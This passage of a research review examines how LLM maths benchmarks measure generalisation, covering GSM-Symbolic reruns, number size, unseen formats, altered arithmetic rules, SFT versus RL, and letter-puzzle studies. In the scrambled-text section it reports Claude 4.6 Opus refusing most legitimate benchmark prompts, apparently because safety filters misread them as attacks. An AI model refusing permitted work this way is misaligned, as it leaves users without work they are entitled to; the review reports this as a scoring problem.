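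Ivanova and colleagues estimated the effect of larger numbers on Sophie's problem. They tested Phi-3.5-mini and Llama3-8b-instruct on a range of additions and fitted a formula that predicts the chance of a correct sum from the number of digits and carries. With the template's ranges, Phi-3.5-mini's chance of being correct is 94.9% on the first addition, 94.1% on the second and 92.0% on the last step, which they treated as another addition. Its chance of getting all three right is 0.949 × 0.941 × 0.920 ≈ 0.82, compared with 0.866 for smaller ranges that include the original values. The difference of 4.5 points is close to the 5.9 points that Phi-3.5-mini lost on the whole benchmark. The difference is 0.8 points (0.982 against 0.990) for Llama3-8b-instruct, which lost no accuracy on the benchmark.

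This match is suggestive, but it comes from a single template, and the formula seems to underestimate Phi-3.5-mini's arithmetic. It implies that the model would fail 13% of the time on three small additions. The model failed only 12% of the original problems, counting errors of every kind, and some of the original problems take more than three steps.

### Whether the drop exceeds chance

Mirzadeh and colleagues used a one-sample t-test to show that the drops were not due to chance. The test compares the 50 scores on the variants with the single score on the originals. For Gemma2-9b-it, the average of the 50 scores has a standard error of only 0.4 points, so a drop of 7.9 points looks very large. But the test treats the original score of 87.0 as exact, even though it comes from just 100 problems.

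Ivanova and colleagues instead used Fisher's exact test, which allows for chance in both scores. For a score of 87 out of 100, their confidence interval for the true accuracy runs from 79.0% to 92.2%, which just includes 79.1%. When they tested each of the 25 models separately, three did significantly worse on the variants (Gemma-7b, Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 and Phi-2) and one, Llama3-8b, did significantly better. In a revised version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not significant under these assumptions, which they don't share.

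Fisher's test probably errs in the other direction. It treats the originals and the variants as unrelated problems, but every set of variants renumbers the same 100 originals. If the original numbers were no easier for a model than the new ones, its score on the originals would be like its score on one more set of variants. Gemma2-9b-it's score on the originals is 2.6 standard deviations above its average across the 50 sets, and Phi-3.5-mini's is 1.7 above. Ivanova and colleagues could not account for the pairing because they didn't have results for individual problems.

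They also tested for a common trend across models. Models from the same family are not independent, so they picked seven that were as unrelated as possible, once preferring the largest model in each family and once the smallest. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether paired differences lean in one direction, gave two-sided p-values of 0.047 and 0.078. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no real difference. This is weak evidence of a general drop, and the test can't identify the cause, because larger numbers would affect all seven models.

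### Repeated rows in the results

Two of the four significant results rest on figures that are very probably wrong. The full results give Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned version, Gemma-7b-it, the same score on the variants, 25.6 with a standard deviation of 3.25, although they scored 50.0 and 33.0 on the originals. Llama3-8b and Llama3-8b-instruct also share a score on the variants, 74.6 with a standard deviation of 2.94, although they scored 61.0 and 74.0 on the originals. Three more pairs of Gemma models have identical entries. One pair might tie by chance, but five pairs are unlikely to agree in both the average and the standard deviation unless someone copied the figures from one row to the other.

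In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran the benchmark on 20 of the open models. Gemma-7b scored 48.0 on the originals and 47.7 on the variants, a drop of 0.3 points instead of the published 24.4. Llama3-8b scored 55.0 and 47.4, a drop of 7.6 points instead of the published gain of 13.6. The instruction-tuned versions came much closer to the published scores on the variants, with 22.8 for Gemma-7b-it and 69.9 for Llama3-8b-instruct, so the repeated figures probably come from these versions.

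Długosz and colleagues found differences of up to 27 points between their scores and the published ones, and they suspect the main reason is that the models have changed since the first study. But every difference of more than 11 points involves the base model in one of the five pairs. The repeated rows are a more likely explanation for these large differences. Without the two doubtful results, only two models in Ivanova and colleagues' tests changed significantly, Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 and Phi-2, and both did worse on the variants.

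### A regression that compares like with like

In the rerun, 19 of the 20 models scored lower on the variants, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. Długosz and colleagues had the result for every problem, so they could analyse each model's answers with a mixed model. This is a kind of regression that allows for the fact that an original and its 50 variants share a template. In statisticians' notation, the full version is:

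Correct ~ Variant + number load + (1 | template)

"Correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and "Variant" is 0 for an original and 1 for a new version. The last term gives every template its own baseline difficulty, so a template that a model always fails doesn't distort the comparison. The regression estimates how each factor changes the odds of a correct answer. A model with an 80% chance of answering correctly has odds of 4 to 1. An odds ratio of 0.5 for variants would halve those odds to 2 to 1, or a 67% chance.

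To see which effects could be due to chance, the authors refitted the regression 2,000 times on random draws of the templates and counted how often the effect changed direction. Before they added number load to the regression, 8 of the 20 models showed a significant drop and none showed a significant rise. If nothing had changed, twenty tests at the 5% level would produce one false alarm on average. Eight is many more than that, but all the models answered the same problems, so an unlucky choice of originals could affect several of them together. After a correction for the number of tests, only Phi-2 still had a significant drop, of 20.3 points.

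Number load is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of all the whole numbers that appear as digits in a problem's text, so it grows by 1 when one of those numbers becomes ten times as large. Sophie's original problem has a load of log 31 + log 8 + log 9 + log 62 ≈ 5.1. In one variant, Valeria has 71 blocks, 47 stuffed animals and 30 rings, and the bouncy balls bring the total to 238, which gives a load of 7.4. For Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1, each extra unit of load multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.77. The change from Sophie's numbers to Valeria's would multiply the odds by about 0.56, which would lower a 50% chance of a correct answer to 36%.

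The variants also generally contain larger numbers. Długosz and colleagues compared the integers in the two sets of problem texts with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov (K-S) test, which finds the point where two cumulative distributions are furthest apart. The share of integers at or below that point is 12 percentage points lower in the variants (a K-S statistic of 0.12). They see this as contradicting Mirzadeh and colleagues' statement that the range of numbers doesn't increase significantly. That statement was about final answers, not the numbers in the questions, but Mirzadeh and colleagues' own figures show that the answers also shift towards three digits.

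Four of the eight drops (those of Phi-3.5-mini, Gemma-2b, Gemma-7b-it and Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1) were no longer significant once number load was added to the regression. But a drop can lose significance without disappearing. For Phi-3.5-mini, the odds ratio for variants rose from 0.33 to 0.59, so number size seems to account for a good part of its drop. For Gemma-2b, it rose only from 0.42 to 0.49 and number load had no significant effect, so the extra term mainly made the estimate less certain.

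The drops for Phi-2, Gemma2-9b, Mathstral-7b and Llama3-8b stayed significant before the correction for the number of tests. Długosz and colleagues acknowledge that number load is a crude measure. It leaves out fractions and decimals, and it doesn't account for whether the solver has to add or divide the numbers.

### Letting a computer do the arithmetic

A more direct way to remove arithmetic slips is to have the model write programs, as Prasad and colleagues did. Długosz and colleagues did this with the eight models that had shown a significant drop. They rewrote the eight solved examples in the prompt as short Python functions, in one version with headings for the given quantities and the target. They also tried two versions in ordinary language, one that only reworded the solutions and one that added the same kind of headings. These are three models' scores on the originals and the variants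 with each prompt:

| Solved examples in the prompt | Phi-2 | Gemma2-9b | Mathstral-7b |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in GSM-Symbolic | 60.0 → 39.7 | 69.0 → 61.1 | 82.0 → 75.1 |
| Reworded | 45.0 → 37.0 | 67.0 → 61.5 | 73.0 → 68.7 |
| Reworded, with headings | 63.0 → 46.0 | 72.0 → 71.2 | 78.0 → 77.7 |
| Code | 63.0 → 66.6 | 68.0 → 65.8 | 75.0 → 78.9 |
| Code, with headings | 66.0 → 63.8 | 68.0 → 67.9 | 78.0 → 79.6 |

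With either code prompt, number load no longer had a significant effect on any of the eight models. Phi-2's 20-point drop also disappeared. Its score on the originals barely changed, while its score on the variants rose by 27 points with the simpler code prompt. Phi-2 could write correct programs for most of the new versions, which suggests that it had trouble carrying out the steps rather than choosing them. If it had solved the originals mainly by recalling them, it should have kept doing badly on the variants. Blank answers may also have contributed to the drop, since Phi-2 left many problems unanswered, but only with the original prompt.

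For Gemma2-9b and Mathstral-7b, Długosz and colleagues could find no explanation except patterns learned from training data. Both models' scores dropped significantly only with the original prompt, and number load had no significant effect with that prompt. Mathstral's scores fit this account fairly well. It got 82 of the original problems right with the original prompt and between 73 and 78 with the others, possibly because the usual wording helped it with familiar problems.

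The evidence for Gemma2-9b is weaker. Its drop was 7.9 points with the original prompt and 5.5 with the reworded one. Only the larger drop was significant, but the difference between the two is small and may be due to chance. Number load also had a significant effect on both models with the reworded prompt. Długosz and colleagues accept that when a drop disappears with every new prompt, the model may simply be very sensitive to format.

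Llama3-8b's score on the originals fell from 55 to 21 with the reworded prompt and to 16 with the headings, and many of its answers were blank. The authors suggest that following an unfamiliar format interfered with solving the problem. They attribute Gemma-2b's drop to difficulty tracking which number belongs to which object, because the drop disappeared when the prompt had it list the quantities first. But Gemma-2b's score on the variants only rose from 10.9 to 14.5 between the two reworded prompts, while its score on the originals fell from 21 to 12. With so few correct answers, different results on a few problems can make a drop appear or disappear.

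All 20 models in the rerun are open and have at most 27 billion parameters, and stronger models have long since overtaken them. Długosz and colleagues left out the OpenAI models, whose scores had changed little in the first study. GPT-4o lost 0.1 points and o1-mini gained 1.5. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a March rerun with newer Claude models, covered the problems with added statements, not those with changed numbers.

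### Errors of logic with large numbers

Ivanova et al. and Długosz et al. both distinguish arithmetic slips from failures of reasoning, so their criticism of GSM-Symbolic is strongest if larger numbers cause only slips. Shrestha, Kim and Ross examined this in *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) using GSM-Ranges. They made templates from 100 GSM8K problems with small whole numbers and no division, then filled in each template 50 times at each of six levels of number size. Level 1 keeps each number's original digit count. Level 2 uses numbers from 100 to 1,000, and each further level multiplies that range by ten, reaching 1 million to 10 million at level 6. In multiplications, they enlarged only one factor to keep the products manageable.

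When a model's answer was wrong, GPT-4o translated its solution into a short program that followed the same steps, and a computer ran the program. If the result was right, the model had chosen the correct steps and had slipped in the arithmetic or miscopied a number. If it was still wrong, the authors counted an error of logic. They checked 200 of these classifications by hand and agreed with 197. The table gives the percentage of problems with an error of logic, followed by the percentage with only a slip:

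| Model | Originals | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2b | 18 / 3 | 24.3 / 3.6 | 30.9 / 14.7 | 38.5 / 37.2 |
| Mistral-7b-v0.1 | 29 / 12 | 33.3 / 9.3 | 37.5 / 25.1 | 43.3 / 42.0 |
| Mathstral-7b | 7 / 2 | 9.0 / 2.0 | 11.6 / 10.1 | 14.8 / 27.6 |
| GPT-4o | 4 / 0 | 5.1 / 0.1 | 6.9 / 0.8 | 5.3 / 5.2 |

Errors of logic became more common as the numbers grew, although the steps stayed the same. From level 1 to level 6, their rate rose by 14 points for Gemma2-2b and by about 4 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Among the nine models in the main experiment, only GPT-4o showed almost no increase. The increase from level 1 to level 2, the change closest to the one in Sophie's problem, was between 1.4 and 6.6 points. For every model except GPT-4o, slips increased more than errors of logic did. Shrestha and colleagues suspect that training data contains mostly small numbers, so that large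 ones are out of distribution.

The two kinds of error are hard to separate completely. When Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 was given Valeria's problem, it added 71, 47 and 30 and got 158 instead of 148. It then subtracted 238 from 158 and got −80, and its output labelled the problem faulty. A program with the same steps would still get a wrong answer, 148 − 238 = −90, so the GSM-Ranges method would count this as a logical error, although the solution also contains an arithmetic error.

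The models could often still find the right steps for large numbers. Given one attempt per problem, with some randomness in its answers, Gemma2-2b used the right logic on 74 of 100 problems at level 1 and 59 at level 6. Given 48 attempts, it did so at least once on 92 problems at level 1 and 94 at level 6. One success in 48 is a lenient standard, but these results suggest that large numbers made the right approach less likely but still possible.

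Shrestha and colleagues also took calculations that models had got wrong in word problems and gave them to the models on their own. The models did much better. Retesting only the failures inevitably produces some improvement, but the result is still a reason to distrust arithmetic tests that present calculations on their own, such as Mirzadeh and colleagues' first test and the one behind Ivanova and colleagues' formula.

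These findings make the correction for number load harder to interpret. If large numbers also lead models to choose the wrong steps, the correction removes some reasoning errors along with the arithmetic errors. If large numbers are rare in training data, it also removes part of the effect of novelty. A drop that shrinks after the correction is therefore related to the size of the numbers, but it may not consist only of arithmetic errors.

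Level 1 of GSM-Ranges avoids this difficulty because it changes the numbers without making them longer. The nine models' total error rate was on average only 1.5 points higher than on the original problems, and two models improved. Mathstral-7b and Mistral-7b-v0.1, which were tested in both experiments, lost 2.0 and 1.6 points at level 1, compared with 6.9 and 5.0 points in the rerun of GSM-Symbolic. The experiments used different problems and prompts, and 100 originals allow only a rough comparison, but these figures suggest that larger numbers account for more of the drop than memorised problems do.

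Newer models had less trouble with large numbers. Shrestha and colleagues tested OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini on 100 problems per level, and at every level it made errors of logic on 4 to 6 problems and at most two slips. However, its average response grew from 253 tokens on the original problems to 580 at level 6. Gemma2-2b is the clearest exception to the small changes at level 1. Its total error rate rose by 6.9 points, almost entirely from errors of logic. The numbers at that level were no longer than the originals, so the increase is what one would expect if the model had memorised some of the GSM8K problems.

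## Building a test set with unseen formats

In the GSM-Symbolic rerun, several accuracy drops disappeared when only the prompt changed, so the presentation of a problem can matter as much as its numbers. A format split tests this by presenting familiar kinds of problem in a way not seen in the training data. Researchers use the word "format" for four different changes, one of which changes the problem's answer.

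### Four changes under one name

| Change | Problem as the model receives it | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Solve 3x + 5 = 26. | 7 |
| Rewording | For which x does 3x + 5 equal 26? | 7 |
| New notation or layout | Solve this equation, whose characters are in reverse order: 62 = 5 + x3. | 7 |
| New answer style | Solve 3x + 5 = 26. Give the answer as a word. | seven |
| New rule | Solve 3x + 5 = 26. All numerals are in base seven. | 5 |

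A reworded problem should keep the same quantities, relations between them and question. A small change in word order can change the equation: "five more than three times a number" is 3x + 5, but "three times five more than a number" is 3(x + 5). To catch such errors, the builder can ask somebody who hasn't seen the original to write the equation for each new version, and keep only the versions whose equation matches the original. The builder can check the model the same way by prompting it to write the equation without solving it.

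A new notation keeps all the information but adds a decoding step. One program produces the new version and a second restores the original. Any mismatch means information has been lost. The builder also asks the model to restore the original text, to check that it can decode the notation. A wrong answer can also reveal a decoding error. A model that answers 19 to the reversed equation has solved 62 = 5 + 3x, so it misread the equation before starting the algebra.

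A new answer style leaves the problem itself unchanged, so the builder mainly has to check the scoring script by running it on wrong answers and on correct answers in every form it should accept. A question such as "Write 7 as a word" tests whether the model can produce the style at all.

A new rule keeps the equation's text but changes its meaning. A program has to recompute every answer and should drop problems whose answer is the same under both rules. The comprehension check then tests the rule on its own. For example, the number after 26 in base seven is 30, and a model that answers 27 is still counting in decimal. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) used checks of this kind when comparing models on eleven tasks under the usual rules and altered ones. The models kept some ability under the altered rules but did clearly worse.

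A comprehension check also lets the builder estimate how much of a generalisation gap comes from misreading the new format. Suppose a model solves 90% of the ID problems and 60% of the new-format problems, and passes the check on 75% of the new-format problems. If it fails every problem it misreads, and those problems are no harder than the rest, misreading alone would lower its score to 0.90 × 0.75 = 67.5%. That accounts for 22.5 points of the 30-point gap and leaves 7.5 for other causes. These may include returning to the old rule halfway through a long solution, which a model can do even after passing an easy check.

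### Scrambled text with a decoding rule

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, applied 13 reversible changes to problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Some reverse the order of words or letters, or write the text in a zigzag across a grid. Others interleave two problems, or swap words for their opposites and define the swaps in the prompt. Every version comes with its decoding rule and an instruction to restore the problem before solving it, except for one that only inserts "not not" before some words.

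The authors confirmed with scripts that each original could be recovered. They also had to clean the text first, because reversing mathematical typesetting code can create a control character that deletes the character next to it. They cleaned the unscrambled problems in the same way, so the cleaning can't explain a gap between the two sets.

On average, accuracy fell by only 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 47% for the open model Qwen3-30B and 53% for the smaller Nemotron-7B. It fell by 52% for Claude 4.6 Opus, mainly because the model refused most of the prompts with rearranged symbols. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified these prompts as attacks. They count refusals as failures, so Claude's score is a poor measure of its reasoning.

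Changing only the layout of the text made a large difference to accuracy. On the 2024 problems, Gemini solved 99% when the text ran back and forth along rows and 65% when it ran up and down columns. Qwen3-30B solved 16% and about 1%, respectively. The mathematics is the same in both layouts, so the difference must come from the decoding or from its side effects, such as a context full of intermediate work. Columns are probably harder because neighbouring characters no longer form words, so the text doesn't split into the model's usual tokens.

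Golikov and colleagues conclude that the open models' reasoning is overfit to standard text. But they score only the final answer, not the restored problem, so their scores can't distinguish a model that decodes badly from one that decodes well and then reasons badly. Even a model that copies each character correctly 99.9% of the time would restore a 400-character problem without error in only 0.999⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 67% of cases. Some models may also have run out of tokens, since answers that reached the 32,000-token limit counted as wrong. On one layout, Nemotron-7B wrote 27,000 tokens on average and solved no problems. All the models coped fairly well with swapped words, which need little decoding. The results are therefore better evidence that the models struggle to restore scrambled text than that they struggle with mathematics.

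The effect of a change in notation is even harder to interpret when a test mixes it with other changes. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, rewrote GSM8K problems with longer numbers, with decimals or in base two, and pooled all the versions into one test. The 13-billion-parameter model OLMo 2 scored 82.0% on the originals and 25.6% on the pooled test, but we can't tell from these scores how much of the drop came from the notation. In one example from a related task, the model had to halve 100101100, which is 300 in binary. It correctly wrote 10010110 but then made a mistake in converting this to decimal, a step the original problem didn't need, and got 180 instead of 150.

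The same study includes a task on capitalising book titles. In the unusual version, the model has to capitalise the first letter of the last word. When OLMo 2 answered directly, its accuracy fell from 87.5% on the usual version to 47.8% on the unusual one, a generalisation gap of about 40 points. When it wrote out its steps, accuracy rose from 26.7% to 53.1%, a gap of about minus 26 points.

### When the form of the answer lowers the score

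A model can also work out the right answer but be marked wrong because of the required output format. COGS, a test of how well models handle new sentence structures, requires the model to translate English sentences into logical formulas. *ReCOGS* (Wu, Manning and Potts, 2023) showed that incidental details of these formulas caused much of the failure on the hardest splits. For instance, the formulas name variables after word positions, so longer sentences require position numbers that the model has rarely or never had to write. Rewriting the formulas in equivalent forms allowed even basic models to make progress on splits that had seemed impossible. The revised benchmark was still difficult, so the original notation had exaggerated a real weakness.

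Longer answers bring another difficulty because the model has to produce an end-of-sequence token, a special token that marks the end of the output, at the right point. Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020), in *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, trained some networks with this token and some without it, then compared them in a way that didn't depend on when they stopped. The networks trained without the token did much better on sequences longer than those in training, and in a bracket-closing task they still worked at ten times the training length. A test of longer answers can therefore measure what a model has learned about when to stop as well as about the task.

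Researchers disagree about how much of language models' sensitivity to prompts is real. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, found that changing only a prompt's formatting could shift one Llama 2 model's score by up to 76 points. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) replied in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity comes from the scoring. Common scoring methods compare the probabilities of fixed answers or look for an exact match, and both can reject a correct answer that is worded differently. In their tests of seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates, scores varied much less between templates when another language model judged the answers.

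This objection is weaker for maths problems whose answer is a single number, because a correct reply can take fewer forms. It also can't explain blank answers, such as those Llama3-8b gave with reworded prompts in the GSM-Symbolic rerun. A lenient judge may also accept wrong answers. A builder can score every response both strictly and leniently, and check by hand the responses where the two scores differ. If the gap is 12 points with strict scoring and 4 with lenient scoring, and the extra accepted answers are correct, 8 points of the gap came from the answer format.

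### New rules for old arithmetic

O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues (2025), in *MATHEMAGIC*, took short calculations from GSM8K solutions and changed the rules of arithmetic in nine ways. In one version a plus sign means multiplication. In others, the model has to add a constant to every result, reverse the digits of every number or give the result in another base. A program generates new problems for each test and computes the answers. The authors used five test sets of 405 problems each. In some prompts they stated the rule, and in others the model had to infer it from solved examples. These are four models' scores in per cent:

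| Model | Rule stated, no examples | Rule stated, 512 examples | Rule not stated, 512 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.7 | 96.4 | 87.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.4 | 76.9 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 81.7 | 81.8 | 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.5 | 72.2 | 38.7 |

Models that did well with a stated rule often failed to infer it from examples, so a low score in the last column doesn't mean that a model can't carry out the calculation. With neither rule nor examples, most models still scored almost 20%, because ordinary arithmetic happens to give the right answer to about a fifth of the problems. In the paper's example, which exchanges the digits 1 and 2, the sum 123 + 10 becomes 213 + 20 = 233, and exchanging the digits again gives 133, the ordinary answer. With 64 examples, the general version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 34.7%, while a version specialised in mathematics scored 20.4%, about what a model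 would score if it ignored the new rule.

O'Brien and colleagues sorted wrong answers by whether they were correct in ordinary arithmetic, wrong under both sets of rules, or unreadable to the scoring script. For Qwen2.5-72B, more examples generally led to fewer ordinary-arithmetic answers and more failed attempts at the new rule. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, gave unreadable answers to 64% of the problems when shown no examples and 22.4% when shown 32, so some of its apparent progress came from formatting its answers better.

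Even a stated rule can be unclear. One sample prompt gives 10 × 3 = 210 as an example of exchanging 1 and 7. This is correct if the exchange applies only to the numbers in the question, since 70 × 3 = 210. But the benchmark's definition also exchanges digits in the result, which would give 270. Every prompt also tells the model to answer "using decimal numbers only", which a model could take as a reason not to convert its answer to base eight. Changing the base was among the hardest rules for Qwen2.5-72B. GPT-5 gained almost 13 points when it received examples as well as the rule, perhaps because the examples cleared up such ambiguities. A comprehension check would help separate these misunderstandings from failures to apply the rule.

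### When the training prompt never changes

A model may also ignore a new rule because it did not need to use the rule in training, a possibility central to a dispute about fine-tuning. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate given answers, with reinforcement learning (RL). In one task, the card game GeneralPoints, the model combines four cards with arithmetic operations to reach 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the OOD test. The other task was navigation in real street scenes. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), SFT gave the model used in the study, Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, strong ID results but poor OOD results, while RL also improved performance under the new rules. SFT was still useful as a first stage because it taught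 the model a stable output format.

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, suspected that the supervised models had learned to ignore the part of the prompt that never varied. To test this, they stated a new rule in the prompt but scored the answers by the old one. They also trained models on prompts with varied rules, and on worked steps instead of answers alone. The table gives success rates in per cent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the card game:

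| Training | Face cards 10 (ID) | Face cards 5 | Face cards 11, 12, 13 | New rule in prompt, old rule in scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only, fixed rule | 71 | 0 | 0 | 68 |
| Answers only, varied rules | 82 | 64 | 6 | 0 |
| Worked steps, fixed rule | 96 | 91 | 86 | 0 |
| Worked steps, varied rules | 97 | 93 | 89 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 92 | 87 | 76 | 0 |

The first row supports their suspicion. The model failed completely when face cards counted as 5, but its answers were usually correct under the old rule, which made face cards worth 10. Lin and colleagues found the same in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Qwen2.5-7B had learned to answer with the words up, down, left and right. When the prompt asked for the digits 1 to 4 instead, it solved none of the puzzles as instructed but 93% if the old words were accepted, so it could still solve them but hadn't adopted the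 new answer format. After training with random words as the names of the moves, it solved 89% with digits. The explanation doesn't fit every case. On the card game, answer-only Qwen2.5-7B scored 23% with face cards worth 5 and only 1% by the old rule.

Lin and colleagues write that varied prompts effectively resolve the failures that Chu and colleagues reported. Their figures support this for face cards worth 5 but not for the original test, where varied prompts raised the Llama model's score only from 0 to 6%. The original test made face cards worth 11, 12 and 13, numbers that never occurred in training, so it changed both the rule and the range of numbers. Worked steps helped with both changes, even when the training prompt stayed fixed.

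The comparison with RL also has two weaknesses. The worked steps came from a model already trained with RL on the same task, so some of the supervised models' success may come from RL. Lin and colleagues also reported each method's scores from the stage of training with the best average across the tests, including the OOD tests, which makes the scores somewhat optimistic.

Later work has mostly examined the conditions of such comparisons. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) notes that Chu and colleagues trained without long chains of thought. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* finds that supervised training generalises much better when it uses as many correct solutions as RL does. The dispute isn't settled. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, an October 2026 survey, cites one study in which RL alone could beat combinations of the two methods,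 and another in which supervised training followed by RL performed best after software bugs were fixed.

### Damaged letter puzzles

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of unknown pretraining data by training models from scratch on letter puzzles. The models had between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters. Each puzzle is a short string with a list of operations. One operation moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, and another moves the first letter to the end. Applied in that order, they turn APPL into NCCY and then CCYN. The model writes out the intermediate string before the answer.

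The models solved every puzzle of the kinds they had trained on but failed on new combinations of operations. One model had trained on three of the four possible pairs of these two operations. On the missing pair, which moves the first letter to the end twice, it wrote the correct intermediate string every time but the correct answer in only 0.01% of cases. Another model had trained only on the alphabet move followed by the position move. When asked to apply the alphabet move twice to HUSP, it correctly wrote UHFC but then applied the position move, as in training.

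For the format test, Zhao and colleagues inserted an unknown token into the puzzle, deleted a token, replaced one with an unknown token, or mixed all three. They raised the noise level from 5% to 30% in steps of five points. Accuracy fell steadily, and insertion did the most damage. Two larger pretrained models showed the same pattern after fine-tuning on the puzzles. Llama3-8B's accuracy fell from 100% to 32.3% at 5% noise and 1.1% at 30%, and Qwen3-14B-Instruct's fell from 100% to 10.0% and 0.2% at the same noise levels. Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" that depends on patterns in the training data.

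Most of these edits are not format changes. Deleting a P from APPL leaves APL, a different puzzle whose answer after both operations is CYN. If the answer key still lists CCYN, no solver could work that out from APL. Changing the key to CYN makes this a test of three-letter strings, on which models trained only on four-letter strings scored 0% even without noise. Replacing a letter with an unknown token destroys information, so even a perfect solver would have to guess among 26 letters. Inserting a token keeps all the letters, but the token never occurred in training and the puzzle includes no instruction to ignore it. Insertion also lengthens the string, and the models scored 0% even on undamaged five-letter strings.

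Zhao and colleagues' results also support this, because noise did more harm among the letters and operations than elsewhere in the prompt. But lost information may not explain the whole decline. If noise damaged each of the six tokens in a puzzle (four letters and two operations) independently, a solver that failed whenever any of them was damaged would still score 0.95⁶ ≈ 74% at 5% noise and 0.70⁶ ≈ 12% at 30%. Both pretrained models scored lower, so either the noise reached more than six tokens or the models also failed on some puzzles with their content intact.

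A better format test would keep the same letters and operations and change only their presentation, for example by putting commas between the letters. A model trained from scratch on one format would probably fail this test too, because it has never seen a comma. The builder would have to include commas in other kinds of training puzzles, so that only their use in this kind was new.

The results for Llama3-8B and Qwen3-14B-Instruct weaken the objection that only tiny models behave this way. But their fine-tuning was long and narrow, with 24,000 steps of 128 examples each, or about 3 million examples. Training with so little variety can teach a model to ignore parts of the prompt, as it did in the card game. The model trained on the same two operations in the same order every time could fit its training data without using their names. The failures on new combinations may therefore reveal more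 about training on a handful of combinations than about chain-of-thought reasoning in general.

### A contrary result under different shifts

Liang, Yuan and Zhou reached a much more favourable conclusion with a similar puzzle in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (November 2026). They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on strings of Greek letters with five possible operations, such as reversing the string or doubling every letter. After training on three-step puzzles with the steps written out, the model solved 99.3% of new three-step puzzles, 95.7% of five-step puzzles, 88.9% of seven-step puzzles and 79.3% of nine-step puzzles. A model trained on answers alone solved 75.9% of three-step puzzles and 5.1% of nine-step puzzles.

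In a second test, one operation appeared in training only on its own, in single-step puzzles. Accuracy on nine-step puzzles was still between 67% and 87%, depending on the operation.

Accuracy fell more on the longer chains than the extra steps alone would explain. A score of 99.3% on three steps corresponds to about 99.8% per step if errors are independent. At that rate, the model would have solved 98% of the nine-step puzzles instead of 79%. Individual steps may have become harder, because one operation doubles the string and strings can therefore grow in longer chains.

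Liang and colleagues also fine-tuned two models on maths problems selected to differ from GSM8K in topic, number of steps or size of the answer, and tested them on GSM8K. Llama2-7B scored at most 2.6 points lower than it did after training on a random selection, and Qwen2.5-3B less than one point lower. The differences between training and test problems were mild, because the training problems came from a collection closely related to GSM8K. Qwen2.5-3B had also already scored 64.4% before this training, compared with 79.2% after training on the random selection.

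Liang and colleagues damaged steps in the training solutions and left the test questions intact, so their noise tests don't contradict those of Zhao and colleagues either. With one damaged step in half of the training solutions, Qwen2.5-3B still scored 75.7%. None of the shifts Liang and colleagues tested changed the format of the test question, so their results can't show that chain-of-thought training makes models robust to new formats.

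The two studies do conflict on whether models can solve puzzles with more steps than they were trained on. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Instruct on two-step puzzles, and it solved 0.26% of three-step puzzles. The smaller Qwen3-4B, trained on three-step puzzles, solved 95.7% of five-step puzzles. A likely reason is that Qwen3-4B's training puzzles were more varied, since five operations allow 125 different three-step sequences while two operations allow only four two-step sequences. Qwen3-4B also had far less fine-tuning, which may have preserved more of its general ability to follow instructions. Model size can't explain the gap, since the smaller model did better, and neither can writing out intermediate strings, which both models did.

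The layout of the written steps also affected accuracy. Each step in Liang and colleagues' training solutions normally restated the current string and the remaining operations. When they trained models without these restatements, average accuracy on seven-step puzzles fell from 85.4% to 67.6%, although the puzzles and operations were the same.

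## Irrelevant tokens that make generalisation look worse

Reformatting a problem often makes it longer, and some OOD splits add text on purpose to test whether a model can ignore it. Added text can lower accuracy in four ways, which have very different implications for what the model can do, so a drop does not by itself show that the model never understood the problem.

### Four ways to lose points

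| How the text lowers the score | Example with 3x + 5 = 26 (solution 7) | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses a distractor in its calculation | "The worksheet has 12 pages." The model subtracts 12 as well as 5 and answers 3. | Change 12 to 15. The wrong answer should change to 2. |
| The text makes the question ambiguous | "Some copies have an 8 instead of the 5." The model answers 6. | Have people solve the problem without seeing the answer key, or rule out the other reading and test again. |
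| The prompt is too long for the model | Ten thousand tokens of unrelated prose come before the equation. | Vary the amount of neutral text and keep the equation next to the question. |
| The needed information is in an unfamiliar position | The same prose separates the equation from the question. | Keep all the text and move only the equation. |

Changing the distractor's number can show that the model uses it, but not that this is a mistake, because a solver who thinks the remark matters will use its number too. Much of the dispute about distractors in maths problems is over whether using the number is a mistake.

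### One extra sentence

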